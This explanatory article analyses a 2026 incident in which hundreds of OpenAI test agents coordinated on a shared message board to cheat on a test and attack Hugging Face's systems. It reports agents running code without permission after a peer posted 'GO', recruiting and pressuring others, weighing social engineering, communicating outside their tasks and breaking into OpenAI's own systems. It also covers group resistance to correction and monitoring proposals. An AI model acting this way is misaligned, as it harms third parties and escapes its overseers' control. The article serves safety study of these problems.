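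The participation rate depends on which agents one counts. The 700 agents that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched and 58% of the 1,200 that used the board. But not all 1,200 were active at the time of the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined.

Conventions developed on the board without anyone designing them. On 9 July, for example, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time other agents adopted it. One agent copied a mailbox seven minutes after it appeared, because a mailbox was easier to search than the crowded main board.

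Agents also adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another's work, with mixed success. In one case, an agent waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and a later wave of agents adopted the practice.

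On the board, unlike in the naming game, an idea could reach hundreds of agents at once instead of passing from pair to pair, and some agents had far more influence than others. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it, directly or through others.

A mistaken belief also spread. Many of the agents had found a way to produce the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the test would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. The test had no such check, but hundreds of agents looked for a way round it, and sharing information made them more confident that it existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did not improve their scores.

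### Influence and prior inclination

Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, often on impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents there were therefore not a random sample, and their high participation does not by itself show that messages persuaded them to misbehave.

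OpenAI also found signs of the behaviour in earlier training. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission. An agent left its first message for others on 12 May, about two months before the attack.

Agents also appear to have influenced one another. One agent hesitated because its task did not permit it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents gave up their chance of passing the test to gather information for the group. Some had little to lose, because they had few resources left or thought they had already disqualified themselves, but recruiters still pressured them.

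The rise in participation is harder to interpret. On 11 July, after one agent announced a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% over several hours. The announcement clearly affected what they did, but it also gave them a new opportunity, so agents that had wanted to cheat all along would have joined at the same time as agents that others had persuaded.

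The two explanations can overlap, because an inclination to cooperate can make an agent easier to influence. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began because some models had learned to work with other agents during training and carried this habit into settings where they were supposed to be alone. METR also reports that agents wanted to help their "peers", even when they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks.

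Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes two that judged the activity wrong and decided to leave. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* (as copied on the online forum LessWrong) describes another that called it malicious and did not take part. Others objected only to particular steps. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, but noted that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system) and asked the others to approve or veto it. Another agent rejected the idea.

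Will Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that no evidence had emerged of agents trying to report or stop the group. OpenAI's account, published the same day, partly contradicts this. OpenAI reported that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but gave no example of an agent reporting the activity to a person.

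OpenAI does not say how many agents refused. METR's figures imply that fewer than 54 of the 533 agents did not join quickly, but some of these may have been busy with something else. Some of those that joined may have taken part only briefly.

The evidence has other limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from METR's report, although METR states that these removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR warns that the model may have given too favourable an account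 of the agents' reasoning.

The incident also does not show how much more dangerous a group is than the same agents working separately. METR judges that the group reached goals even long-running individual agents probably could not have reached. For example, an agent that ended its own run to test something could help only the agents that remained. But Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups found about as many security flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where several agents can act before a defender responds.

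### Testing agents alone, in pairs and in groups

Quadir reports that the naming-game researchers advise testing a range of group sizes. Testing one Llama agent's first choice, or a pair of agents, would have missed the reversal that appeared with six. A single test of a larger group could also mislead, because Qwen's outcome for one word pair remained uncertain in groups of thousands.

Still, the study simulated a million agents using only the responses of single agents, so it does not show that tests on individual agents are useless. The tests needed to cover how an agent responds to different histories as well as how it acts at the start. Testing those histories was possible because the game had only two words and agents remembered five interactions. With ten words, there would be about ten billion possible memories, and a real message board allows far more.

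A similar approach could help separate the influence of other agents from an agent's own inclination to misbehave. Researchers could give copies of one agent the same impossible task in a sealed environment. Some copies would find no messages, some would find useful information without encouragement, and others would find the same information with requests to join in. If misbehaviour rose only in the last group, persuasion would be the likely cause. METR could not test the main model after the incident because OpenAI had deactivated it.

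Such a test would not show which agents start a message board. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would try to start one. A test of 100 agents would include such an agent about 1% of the time, while a run of 20,000 would include at least one 86% of the time. Once one agent succeeds, the others only need to find the board.

A safety result for an agent in one setting may not apply to copies of it in another, even before the copies interact. For example, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

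Anderson argues that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. He cites a proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group. He also warns that copies of a model may fail together, and recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family. However, he cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues finding that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

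Developers have published few tests of groups of agents. Anderson found only two kinds in the documents that accompany new models: a set of basic tests of group abilities for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, announces proposals for governing systems with many agents. The proposals come from a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The memo calls for standard agent identities, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

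The July incident illustrates why several of these are needed. The agents had trouble establishing who had sent a message. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI was also late to contain the incident and began to stop the remaining test runs only on 19 July.

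The naming-game results give little support for a single number of agents above which stricter rules should apply. The group size at which an outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A rule could instead require developers to test groups up to the size they plan to deploy. That size would have to include every agent that could reach the others if its isolation failed, because each agent in OpenAI's test was supposed to be working alone.
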